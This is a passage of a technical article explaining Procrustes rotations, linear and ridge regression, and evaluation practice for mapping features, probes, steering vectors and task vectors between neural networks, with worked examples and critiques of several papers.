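# Orthogonal Procrustes, linear regression and covariance methods for mapping features between neural networks

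## What it means to map one network's features onto another's

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. Two networks that started from different random weights, or were trained on different data, can both represent that a sentence is about a dog but use quite different numbers to do so. A map between them is a rule, usually a single matrix, that converts one network's numbers into the other's. Researchers can use it to transfer labels from a well-studied model to a new one, or to change one model's behaviour with a vector computed in another. The simplest maps are linear: a rotation, an unconstrained matrix fitted by least squares, or a matrix computed from the covariances between the two sets of numbers.

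### Activations, directions and features

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, feed questions with true or false answers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and take the activation from layer 14 of 32 at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This activation is a vector with several thousand entries. A layer's *feature space* is the space that contains all such vectors, and every layer of every model has its own.

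A *concept direction* is a direction in a feature space that tracks or promotes a concept. Truthfulness is the standard example. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across many topics. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that concepts are generally represented as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) extends it from simple attributes such as sentiment to political ideology. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Mapping a concept between two networks requires only the weak version, and only for that concept.

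A *probe* is a direction used to detect a concept in a model's activations. A high inner product between the probe and an activation counts as evidence that the concept is present. A *steering vector* is added to the activations while the model runs, to shift the output toward the concept. The usual way to compute one for truthfulness is to subtract the mean activation over false answers from the mean over true answers. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies the same method to images, subtracting the mean activation for one class of pictures from the mean for another and checking whether steering with the difference changes the model's caption. The paper explains that steering is useful because a probe can find a pattern in the activations that the model never uses.

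Probes and steering vectors are stored in code as arrays of the same length, and people use them interchangeably. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object to this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Their example is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which uses the same vector in two ways. It adds the vector to the activations, where the vector's length matters, and elsewhere removes the activations' component along the vector, where only the line it lies on matters. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. The distinction matters when mapping a direction from one network to another, because a change of coordinates transforms a displacement, such as a steering vector, differently from a readout, such as a probe.

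A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that represents each activation using a few of many thousands of features. People or other language models can label those features by looking at the text that triggers them. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model in which feature 13419 is labeled "Chess-related terminology and figures" and feature 5095 concerns dreams.

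### Why the coordinates do not match

A network's task does not determine the order of its neurons. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that most measures for comparing networks therefore treat the order as arbitrary. Activations can also change in ways much more general than reordering without affecting the network's outputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, consider activations X that feed a fully connected layer with weights V, so that the next layer depends on X only through the product XV. If XA replaces X and A⁻¹V replaces V, for any invertible matrix A, the product is still (XA)(A⁻¹V) = XV, so the network gives the same outputs even though every number in its activations may have changed.

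If "dog" points along (1, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space, rotating the space by 90 degrees and adjusting the next layer to match makes "dog" point along (0, 1). Adding the old vector (1, 0) to the new activations then pushes the network toward whatever now lies on the first axis. Separately trained networks also often have layers of different widths, so a vector from one may have the wrong number of entries for the other. The two networks may also hold different information, in which case a map between them can only be approximate.

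Even an approximate map can save a lot of the work of training an SAE, describing its features and validating the descriptions, which ordinarily has to be repeated for each new model. Puri and colleagues claim that aligning a new model to an already labelled space, which they call a Concept Atlas, reduces this work by one to two orders of magnitude. They map the chess feature from Gemma into a Llama model and look for the Llama neurons that align with it.

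Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, reuse text instead of SAE labels. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, can turn a phrase such as "red food" into a vector in the same space as its image vectors. Once a map connects a purely visual network to CLIP's space, the phrase can be used to search that network's activations too. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, reuse steering vectors. For each word, they compute the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. They then subtract the "dog" vector from the "elephant" vector in a text-only language model, map the difference into a model that processes images, and ask that model what a photograph of a dog shows.

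### How to fit a map

Mapping features requires *paired activations*, which are collected by running the same inputs through both models and recording a vector from each. For language models, Sadeghi and Becker use 12,800 neutral texts made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each included once in full and once cut to its first half. None of these texts are labeled for truthfulness or sentiment, so the map is fitted without special help on the concepts it will later transfer. Models of different kinds need equivalent inputs, such as an image and its caption. The pairs can also be words, as in Murphy and Brostow's work, where a row holds each model's vector for "elephant".

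Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between models, so the tenth token in one model may not correspond to the tenth in another. Puri and colleagues handle this by max-pooling, which keeps each coordinate's largest value over the whole sequence. Sadeghi and Becker use the vector at the last token instead. Max-pooling is slightly odd because people fit the map to peak values but then apply it to vectors at single tokens.

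The next step is centring, which subtracts from each coordinate its average over the fitting set. This removes any constant offset between the two spaces and has the same effect as fitting an intercept. Some authors also rescale every row to length 1. The squared distance between two unit vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine. Since a rotation preserves lengths, finding the rotation that minimises squared error is then the same as finding the one that maximises cosine similarity. This equivalence doesn't hold for an unconstrained matrix, which can change the lengths.

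Then one fits the map on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This split is essential because an unconstrained matrix can reproduce the fitting set perfectly, even when the pairing is nonsense, if the source has at least as many coordinates as there are fitting examples and the examples are linearly independent. Puri and colleagues fit on 500,000 text sequences and test on another 500,000. Murphy and Brostow fit their maps between language models on 6,000 words and test on 300 words that share no stem with them, since a map fitted on "elephants" would need almost no generalization to get "elephant" right.

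In symbols, let X be the matrix whose n rows are the source network's activations, with d_A columns, and let Y hold the target network's activations for the same inputs in the same order, with d_B columns. The map is the d_A × d_B matrix W in

Y ≈ XW,

and a steering vector v from the source, written as a row, becomes vW in the target. Papers do not agree on this layout. Many write activations as columns and put the matrix on the left, which transposes it.

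| Work | Its own formula | The matrix W in Y ≈ XW |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | h_B ≈ M h_A + b | Mᵀ |
| Murphy and Brostow | v_B ≈ W v_A | the transpose of their W |
| Moayeri and colleagues | f_t(x) ≈ Wᵀ f_s(x) + b | their W, unchanged |
| Puri and colleagues | A_s ≈ A_c Tᵀ | Tᵀ, with the labelled atlas as source |

The subscript on Puri and colleagues' matrix T indicates a map from the new model to the atlas, but their equation multiplies the atlas activations by T to approximate the new model's. The direction is easy to get wrong, and the mistake is hard to notice when both spaces have the same width. The transpose of a rotation is its inverse, so the code runs without an error but maps every vector in the wrong direction.

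### What the scores reward

*Squared reconstruction error* is ‖Y − XW‖², the sum of the squared differences between the mapped activations and the real ones. Researchers often convert it into R², the share of the target's variance that the map accounts for, which for centred data is 1 − ‖Y − XW‖²/‖Y‖². Both measures depend most on accuracy where the target's activations vary most. Suppose the target has one coordinate with variance 100 and another with variance 1, and truthfulness lies entirely in the second. A map that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and the second not at all loses truthfulness entirely, yet its R² is 100/101, or about 0.99. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that a map preserves a particular feature. Moayeri and colleagues supplement R² with *retained accuracy*, which is the accuracy of the target model's own classifier on the mapped activations divided by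 its accuracy on the target's activations.

*Cosine similarity* compares the direction of each mapped vector with that of its true partner and ignores length. It can make a map look more accurate than it is when the data are uncentred, because a large shared average makes all the vectors point in similar directions.

*Top-1 retrieval* measures how often the real target vector nearest to a mapped test vector is its true partner. If cosine similarity determines which vector is nearest, a map that gets every direction right but halves every length still scores perfectly. A map with small errors can score badly when the candidates are close together. Random guessing among N candidates succeeds with probability 1/N, so the score means little without the number of candidates. Mean reciprocal rank, which Puri and colleagues report, gives partial credit when the true partner isn't ranked first, with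 1/2 for second place and 1/3 for third.

Researchers usually report probe performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher probe score than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a map can distort a space considerably and the probe can keep a high AUROC, as long as examples with the concept still score higher than examples without it.

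The *steering effect* is a change in the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering increases the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measure the shift in odds between positive and negative words. Any vector will change the output if it is applied strongly enough, so they compare vectors at strengths that produce the same amount of side effect, measured by how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. Puri and colleagues instead have a language model judge whether the generated text expresses the concept, and score the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. Going from 10% to 55% of texts would score 50, since 45 points is half of the 90 available. Their score uses the best result over all the strengths they try and does not account for side effects, so it does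 not measure the same thing as Sadeghi and Becker's.

Murphy and Brostow measure how a mapped vector affects words other than the target. Pushing a model toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they check whether the mapped vector produces the same pattern across 2,499 other words as the receiving model's own vector. A map that gets the target word right but the other words wrong would do poorly on this test.

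### Floors and ceilings

A map's score needs a baseline for comparison. The *shuffled-pair control* keeps both sets of vectors but shuffles the pairing, so "elephant" in one model might be paired with "Tuesday" in the other. The map is then refitted on these mismatched pairs and tested again. Since there is no correspondence left to learn, any remaining score comes from the fitting method or the general shape of the data. In steering experiments, a random direction of the same strength is also a useful control, because it shows how much effect a push in any direction would have.

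At the top end stands the receiver's own vector, the one that a researcher would compute directly in the target model with no map involved. Sadeghi and Becker divide the mapped vector's steering effect by the effect of the target's own. For probes they subtract chance from both sides:

(AUROC of the mapped probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5).

If the target's own probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and the mapped one 0.86, the mapped probe keeps 0.36/0.45, or 80%, of the target probe's advantage over chance. That figure is somewhat generous because AUROC is compressed near its maximum. On the d′ scale, which measures how many standard deviations separate the two classes, the figure is about 66%. The target probe's score is not a strict upper limit, because its vector is estimated from finite data and a mapped vector can occasionally beat it.

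### Measuring similarity without a map

Many papers compare networks without producing a map that could take a vector from one network's space to the other's. For example, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, measures how closely two networks' Gram matrices agree. A network's Gram matrix contains the inner products between its activations for every pair of inputs. If X and Y are the two networks' centred activation matrices, with one row per input, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), using Frobenius norms. It equals 1 when the Gram matrices of the centred activations are proportional, and it doesn't change when either space is rotated or uniformly rescaled.

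A high CKA is an encouraging sign for fitting a rotation, but computing it doesn't produce the rotation. Model stitching is closer to the practical aim. One trains a small linear layer to join the early part of one network to the late part of another, then checks whether the hybrid still works. Even so, similar behaviour is limited evidence of similar representations because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two models can give similar outputs from dissimilar activations.

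Similarity scores are also the main evidence for the *Platonic representation hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", and that images and text are two projections of the same underlying world. If the hypothesis is right, maps between large models should keep getting easier to fit.

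*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raises a serious objection to how similarity is measured, showing that even unrelated networks can have raw similarity scores well above zero. In an idealised case with independent coordinates, two unrelated networks with 1,000 coordinates each, compared on 1,000 inputs, would get a raw CKA of about one half. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further, and larger models have more layers to search. The paper corrects for both effects with the shuffled-pair control, repeating the layer search on every shuffle. After this correction, much of the apparent global convergence disappears, but the networks still agree about which inputs are near neighbours. The paper therefore proposes a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis about shared neighbourhoods.

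Researchers can fit a map without settling this dispute. Puri and colleagues cite both the Platonic and the linear representation hypotheses as motivation, but their method requires only that the two models being mapped line up well enough, which can be checked on held-out data.

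## Fitting a rotation with orthogonal Procrustes

Suppose for now that both networks have the same width d. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the d × d matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The constraint means that the columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying by Q preserves lengths and angles. The method is named after Procrustes, a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed, although a rotation doesn't stretch anything. Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966, and people still use it.

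### The solution

Expanding the squared norm gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY) + ‖Y‖²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation changes the length of no row, so ‖XQ‖² = ‖X‖², and ‖Y‖² doesn't involve Q at all. Minimising the error therefore means maximising tr(QᵀM), where M = XᵀY is the cross-covariance matrix. This trace is just the sum, over all the pairs, of the inner product between the mapped source vector and its partner in the target.

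The next step is the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, so

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣZ) = σ₁z₁₁ + … + σ_d z_dd, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum therefore can't exceed σ₁ + … + σ_d, and it reaches that value when Z = I. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives

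Q = UVᵀ.

The columns of U and V pair each source direction uᵢ with a target direction vᵢ, and σᵢ measures how strongly the activations along the two vary together. Using M itself as the map would send uᵢ to σᵢvᵢ, so the few directions with large σ would dominate the output. Q drops Σ and sends each uᵢ to vᵢ without changing its length. The drawback is that Q also preserves the full length of directions with a tiny σ, whose pairing may reflect only noise.

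Substituting Q into the expansion gives the smallest possible squared error, ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d). Klabunde and colleagues list its square root among their measures of the distance between two networks. This distance can be computed from the singular values without forming Q.

### Centring, scale and reflections

Most people centre the activations before fitting. For example, Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, subtract each network's mean, μ_X or μ_Y, when aligning small networks trained on handwritten digits. Without centring, M contains an extra term nμ_Xᵀμ_Y, and when the means are large, the first pair of singular directions mostly aligns the two means. An activation x maps to (x − μ_X)Q + μ_Y. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the means cancel and it maps to vQ.

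Rescaling every row to length 1 turns the objective into cosine similarity and stops long activations from counting more than short ones. Rescaling after centring moves the means slightly off zero, so the order of the two steps affects the result a little.

Some versions allow a single overall scale factor s and minimise ‖sXQ − Y‖². The best Q stays the same and

s = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ‖X‖².

With this factor, the R² on the centred fitting data is (σ₁ + … + σ_d)² / (‖X‖²‖Y‖²). Murphy and Brostow report the square root of this R² for their word vectors. It is 0.77 between language models in late layers and 0.40 after shuffling the words, which correspond to R² values of roughly 0.59 and 0.16. A rotation can therefore account for some of the variance it was fitted on even when the pairing is meaningless. The factor s affects squared error but not cosine similarity or steering experiments that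 set the strength separately.

The solution may be a reflection, with determinant −1. Wolfgang Kabsch's 1976 method for superimposing molecules rules this out because a molecule and its mirror image can be chemically different. When UVᵀ has determinant −1, the method flips the sign of the last column of U, which raises the squared error by 4σ_d. There is no comparable reason to exclude reflections in feature spaces, because swapping two neurons is a reflection and the order of neurons is arbitrary.

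### Unequal widths

When the source is narrower than the target (d_A < d_B), Q is a wide matrix. It can still have orthonormal rows, so that QQᵀ = I, and it then preserves the length of every source vector. The derivation still holds because ‖XQ‖² is constant, so the error is minimised by Q = UVᵀ, computed from the compact decomposition that keeps only d_A pairs of directions. The mapped vectors lie in a d_A-dimensional subspace of the target space, so no source vector can reach a target feature outside it.

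When the source space is wider than the target, Q can't preserve every length because it must map some directions to zero. At most, we can require Q to have orthonormal columns, QᵀQ = I, and ‖XQ‖² then depends on which source directions Q keeps. UVᵀ still maximises the matched inner product tr(QᵀM), but it may not minimise the squared error.

The gap can be large. For example, a source might have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the target a single coordinate equal to 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The column (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and fits perfectly. The closed form instead gives roughly (1.00, 0.01), because the first coordinate's large variance dominates M. Its mean squared error is about 16.6, or 45% of the target's variance.

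UVᵀ instead solves the problem you get by padding Y with columns of zeros until the widths match. The padded problem penalises any source variance left over in the empty columns, so its solution favours high-variance directions whether or not they help fit the target. Minimising the original error is known as the unbalanced Procrustes problem, which has no general closed-form solution and is solved iteratively. Papers that map into a narrower space still often use UVᵀ and call it the Procrustes solution.

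A matrix of this kind is a *partial isometry*, which preserves lengths within one subspace and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero. Murphy and Brostow map Llama-3.1-8B activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, to image-patch vectors, which have 1,024, so their map must send at least three quarters of the source dimensions to zero. The ratio ‖vQ‖/‖v‖ measures how much of a concept direction v the map preserves. A ratio of 0.6 means that 36% of the squared length remains. This ratio is worth checking before steering because Murphy and Brostow, like many others, rescale the mapped vector to a standard length before adding it, so even a vector that has lost most of its content is added at full strength.

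Discarding directions makes the map less effective. In the experiment on making an image-reading model name a different object, the full map succeeded in 87% of tests, and a version cut down to 300 dimensions succeeded in 74%. Removing about 70% of the dimensions reduced success less than one might expect, so the leading directions evidently contain most of the information the task needs.

### Too few pairs

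With n centred pairs, M has rank at most n − 1. Murphy and Brostow fit their maps between language models and image classifiers on no more than 588 class names, so those maps can map at most 587 dimensions, however wide the networks are.

If the data have fewer than d usable dimensions, some singular values are zero and the data don't determine the corresponding columns of U and V. Standard software fills these columns with arbitrary perpendicular directions. The resulting Q is still a rotation, but it maps vectors in part of the source space to meaningless directions without shrinking them. Dropping those columns gives a partial isometry that maps the same vectors to zero, which seems safer for steering.

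Having more pairs than coordinates doesn't guarantee that the data determine all of Q. Truong and Phan's networks have 512 activation coordinates, but in the three networks whose rank they measured, the activations from 1,000 images effectively occupied only 45 to 50 dimensions. The fit therefore left Q undetermined on the other 460 or so. To test whether this mattered, they held Q fixed where the data determined it, randomised the rest, and used each version to carry one network's final classifier into another network's coordinates. The classifier's scores did not measurably change, so the undetermined part of Q couldn't explain their remaining error of about 13%.

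This case is favourable because Truong and Phan had trained the networks until each class's activations clustered tightly around their mean, so the classifier depended almost entirely on directions that the images had covered. In a language model, the fitting texts may not cover a concept direction well if they seldom touch on the concept. The same randomisation test would work there too. If different completions of Q map the concept direction to noticeably different directions, the pairs don't determine where it should map.

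Compute and memory are rarely obstacles. Forming M takes about n × d_A × d_B multiplications, and for equal widths the decomposition takes time proportional to d³. For two models of width 4,096, M has about 17 million entries and occupies 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. M can also be computed without storing all the activations. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, keep running totals of XᵀY and of the column sums, discard each batch after adding it, and subtract the effect of the means at the end.

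### Moving a weight update between models

Rinaldi and colleagues use rotations to transfer a *task vector*, which is larger than a concept direction, from one model to another. A task vector is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning it on a task. Their method, THESEUS, does not require training the receiving model on the task. For every linear layer, it fits two Procrustes maps, T_in between the two models' inputs to the layer and T_out between their outputs.

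If τ_A is the change to the source layer's weights, the change for the target layer is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in.

The target's input goes back into source coordinates, the source's weight change acts on it, and the result goes forward into target coordinates. (The main formula printed in the paper has the transposes the other way round, which doesn't multiply out when the widths differ. The derivation in its appendix leads to the version here.)

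The clearest demonstration uses two image models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Adding the source's task vector to the target unchanged raised average accuracy over eight datasets by only 0.28 percentage points, from 60.31%, even though the arrays had the right shape. Rotating the task vector first, with maps fitted on 20 images per class, raised accuracy by 15.16 points.

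THESEUS also works when the target is wider. Rinaldi and colleagues compare it with computing the target's weight change directly by least squares. For this they use a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none), with and without a ridge penalty. The target scored 58.8% before any transfer.

| Batches of 32 images | Pseudo-inverse | Pseudo-inverse with ridge penalty | THESEUS |
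|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4% | 57.7% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 59.6% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 56.8% | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 58.4% | 60.8% | 68.4% |

A random weight change transferred with the same rotations gained less than half a point, so the benefit comes from the content of the task vector. But fine-tuning the target directly reaches 90.4%, and even with 50 batches THESEUS recovers only about a third of that improvement. The transferred update may be more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. After 50 steps, a model that started from it had progressed as far as the original model did after 150.

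The result depends heavily on how the two models' features are paired. Image models divide a picture into patches, and two models may use different numbers of patches. In a test with one batch, transferring from the wider model to a narrower one gained 0.8 points when features were averaged over all patches and 5.9 points when patches were matched by position.

Rinaldi and colleagues claim that THESEUS preserves the overall size of the weight change. Their proof requires T_in and T_out to have orthonormal rows, which is impossible when the source is wider than the target. The maps are then projections, which can remove part of the update. Transfer from a wider source still raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.8% with 20 batches.

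I would be more careful with the paper's comparison of alignment methods. Accuracy drops below 5% when two unconstrained least-squares maps replace the two rotations, but the formula puts the unconstrained maps at a disadvantage because it uses the transpose of T_in to undo T_in, and the transpose is the inverse only for a rotation. The comparison also includes an orthogonal baseline that scores about three points lower than THESEUS, even though their printed formulas are identical. The paper explains the gap by saying that THESEUS matches inputs and outputs jointly, but the formulas don't show this difference.

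### What no rotation can do

For equal widths, (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so the mapped vectors have the same Gram matrix as the originals and the cloud of source activations keeps its shape. An overall scale factor can enlarge or shrink the cloud, but the method cannot stretch one axis relative to another.

Suppose two networks both represent sentiment along their first axis and formality along their second, and agree perfectly about every text except for scale. In the source, sentiment has a standard deviation of 3 and formality has a standard deviation of 1; in the target these are reversed. The correct map divides the first coordinate by 3 and multiplies the second by 3. Procrustes leaves both coordinates unchanged because the axes already match. A pure sentiment vector then has the right direction but is three times too long. The correct map sends (1, 1), an equal mix of the two, to (1/3, 3),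 which is 84 degrees from the sentiment axis, but Procrustes leaves it at 45 degrees.

Steering vectors computed from real texts are usually mixtures of this kind, so the error affects their direction as well as their length. How much it matters depends on how differently the two networks spread their variance. Between language models the error seems modest, because Murphy and Brostow find that an unconstrained linear map does somewhat better than a rotation, and they attribute its advantage to rescaling individual axes.

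## Fitting an unconstrained map with linear or ridge regression

Linear regression drops the requirement that a map preserve lengths and angles. It finds the d_A × d_B matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²,

with no constraint on W at all, so it can stretch some directions and squash others. Unequal widths cause no difficulty.

### The least-squares solution

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives Xᵀ(XW − Y) = 0, or XᵀXW = XᵀY. When XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is

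W = (XᵀX)⁻¹M,

where M = XᵀY is the same cross-covariance matrix that Procrustes uses. For centred data, XᵀX is n times the source's own covariance matrix. An entry of M can be large because a source coordinate predicts the target well, or just because that coordinate varies a lot, and multiplying by (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for the second. If someone doubles a source coordinate throughout the data, regression halves its weights and the predictions stay the same. Procrustes has no such correction.

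Each column of W depends only on the matching column of Y. Regression is therefore d_B separate problems, each predicting one target neuron from all the source neurons. Fitting a rotation can't be split up this way because its columns must be perpendicular to each other.

If there are fewer pairs than source coordinates, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many matrices fit equally well. The usual choice is the pseudo-inverse solution, which has the smallest ‖W‖ and maps any direction orthogonal to every source vector in the data to zero.

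An affine map adds an intercept, Y ≈ XW + b. The best b is μ_Y − μ_X W, and W is the same matrix you would get by fitting centred data. As with a rotation, mapping a steering vector requires only the matrix.

### Ridge and low-rank versions

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the matrix and minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². The same derivation gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹M,

and the inverse now exists for any λ above zero. Take a principal axis of the source activations, with eigenvalue s in XᵀX. Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients along that axis by s/(s + λ). High-variance axes hardly change, while axes with s far below λ nearly vanish from the map. As λ grows without bound, W becomes proportional to M itself.

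A sensible λ depends on the scale of the activations, so Murphy and Brostow set λ to a constant λ₀ times the total variance of the source vectors. For maps between language models, they try values of λ₀ from 0.001 to 10 and keep the one that gives the highest cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the receiver's own on held-out words. With 6,000 words, a source width of 4,096 and λ₀ = 1, ridge shrinks the coefficients along an axis of average variance to 6,000/(6,000 + 4,096), or 59%, of their least-squares values.

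Reduced-rank regression also restricts the map, by limiting its rank. It first computes the ordinary solution W and then the singular value decomposition of the fitted values XW. If V_k contains the first k right singular vectors, the best map of rank k is WV_kV_kᵀ. This map keeps the k target directions in which the predictions vary most. A rank-300 map between two spaces of width 4,096 has about 2.4 million free parameters, compared with nearly 17 million for the full matrix. Limiting the rank may remove a concept that lies in a direction with little variance.

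### Why regression always wins on the training data

Every rotation is one of the matrices that regression can choose, so the best matrix overall can't have a higher training error than the best rotation. The size of the gap also has a simple form. Write Ŵ for the least-squares solution. Its residuals are perpendicular to every column of X, so for any rotation Q

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XŴ − Y‖² + ‖X(Q − Ŵ)‖².

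The last term is zero only when the two maps agree on every training activation. A lower training error for regression is therefore not evidence that the networks differ by more than a rotation. (Ridge has no such guarantee. A large enough penalty can make it fit worse than a rotation even on the training pairs.)

The order can reverse on new data. Suppose the true relation is linear, the source activations follow a normal distribution, and each target coordinate also contains noise with variance τ². With 6,000 pairs and 4,096 source coordinates, ordinary least squares has an expected error per coordinate of about 0.32τ² on the training data and about 3.15τ² on new inputs, because it fits much of the noise. The true map would have an expected error of τ² on both.

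### Free numbers and amplified noise

An unconstrained d × d matrix has d² free parameters. A rotation has d(d − 1)/2, because QᵀQ = I imposes d(d + 1)/2 independent conditions. At d = 4,096, the unconstrained matrix has 16,777,216 free parameters and the rotation has 8,386,560.

This is only a factor of two, which seems too small to explain much. The more important difference is that a rotation can't lengthen anything, whereas regression has to divide by the source variance and so can produce enormous coefficients where that variance is small. Along a source axis with variance v, each of the d_B coefficients has an error with variance

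τ²/(nv).

With 12,800 pairs, 4,096 target coordinates and τ² = 0.1, regression maps a unit vector along an axis of variance 1 with an error of length about 0.18. Along an axis of variance 0.01, the error has length about 1.8, so if the correct image has length 1, the mapped vector is mostly noise.

Coefficient errors along a low-variance axis barely affect prediction scores. A typical activation has a squared component of only v along the axis, so the errors there add about τ²/n to the prediction error per coordinate, whatever v is. But if a concept direction such as truthfulness lies mostly along that axis, the coefficient errors affect its steering vector at full strength, while the held-out R² still looks fine.

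Ridge regression is the standard way to reduce the effect of noise on an unconstrained linear map. In the weight-transfer experiments by Rinaldi and colleagues, adding ridge regularization to the pseudo-inverse helped most when there were the fewest images. Noise also affects Procrustes, because it keeps poorly measured directions at full length.

### Shrinkage from noise in the source

Regression has another weakness that more data can't cure. Suppose two networks share a signal S, with covariance C, and differ by a true rotation Q. Each also has variation of its own:

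X = S + N and Y = SQ + E.

N has variance σ² in every direction, and S, N and E are independent. A trained network usually gives the same activation for the same text, so "noise" here means whatever one network represents and the other doesn't.

As the number of pairs grows, XᵀX/n tends to C + σ²I, because the source noise adds to the source's variance. But XᵀY/n tends to CQ, since the noise in one network is unrelated to anything in the other. Regression therefore tends to

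W = (C + σ²I)⁻¹CQ,

which is not Q. An axis with signal variance v shrinks to v/(v + σ²) of its proper length.

Procrustes uses only CQ. The covariance can be decomposed as C = PΛPᵀ, where P contains the principal axes and Λ their variances. Then CQ = PΛ(QᵀP)ᵀ, which is a singular value decomposition with U = P and V = QᵀP. The Procrustes solution is therefore UVᵀ = PPᵀQ = Q, which is exactly the true rotation, provided every direction has some signal.

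For example, suppose the signal has variances 4 and 0.25 on two axes, and the source noise variance σ² is 0.25. Regression shrinks the first axis to 4/4.25 = 0.94 of its length and the second to 0.25/0.5 = 0.50. A concept direction halfway between the axes therefore turns about 17 degrees toward the high-variance one. Ridge turns it further because its penalty acts like extra source noise of variance λ/n. With λ/n = 0.25, the turn is about 24 degrees.

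Regression still predicts activations better here. The source noise adds 0.36 to its squared error, compared with 0.50 for the rotation, because shrinking an unreliable coordinate reduces the error when predicting from a single noisy activation. But a steering vector is usually a difference between averages over many texts, so most of the noise has already cancelled and shrinkage just distorts the vector. This is why a map that predicts activations better can still transfer concepts worse.

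Statisticians call this effect attenuation bias or regression dilution. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives the same matrix formula for regression in general. Its sequel, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), stresses that errors in the inputs cause the bias, while errors in the outputs only add scatter. Deming regression corrects the bias but requires the noise levels of both the inputs and outputs, which are hard to know for two neural networks.

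The bias may be small for many concepts. The 2024 paper also finds that it can fall as the number of inputs rises if those inputs are correlated, because independent errors would have to align to cause it. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with signal variance 0.25 and noise variance 0.25, the signal variance along their common direction is 25 and the shrinkage factor is 0.99. This reduction in bias does not apply to a concept that only a few neurons represent weakly.

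The comparison also depends on the true map being a rotation and on N and E being independent. If N and E shared variation, it would enter M and could change the rotation that Procrustes finds. The assumption of equal noise in every direction only simplifies the regression formula, and Procrustes recovers Q without it.

### When the true map stretches

In the earlier example of sentiment and formality, where the two networks spread their variance differently, Procrustes maps an equal mix of the two features 39 degrees away from the right direction. Regression gets within about 1 degree even with source noise of variance 0.25, so shrinkage is a minor problem here compared with Procrustes's inability to stretch.

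Something similar happens with real autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (2023), trained the same architecture several times on handwritten digits, then passed one run's compressed vectors through a map into another run's decoder. With ten-dimensional vectors, a rotation plus a shift raised the reconstruction error 37% above the original autoencoder's, while a linear map raised it 7%. The gap narrowed with more dimensions. At 150, the increases were 3% for the rotation plus shift and 0.4% for the linear map.

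The linear map needed few pairs. When it was fitted to 50 images instead of the whole training set, its error in ten dimensions was 9% above the original, while the errors of small non-linear networks fitted to the same 50 pairs were 68% to 79% above. These conditions suit regression because there are only ten coordinates to estimate and both networks were trained on the same data. The results are much weaker evidence about language models with thousands of coordinates.

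### Training the map on the receiver's task

Squared error treats all errors of the same size alike, but the receiving network may ignore one and be badly thrown by another. *Model stitching*, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, allows for this. It freezes both networks and trains only the layer that joins them, to make the hybrid's final output correct. In symbols, with g for the receiver's remaining layers and L for its task loss, training minimises the average of

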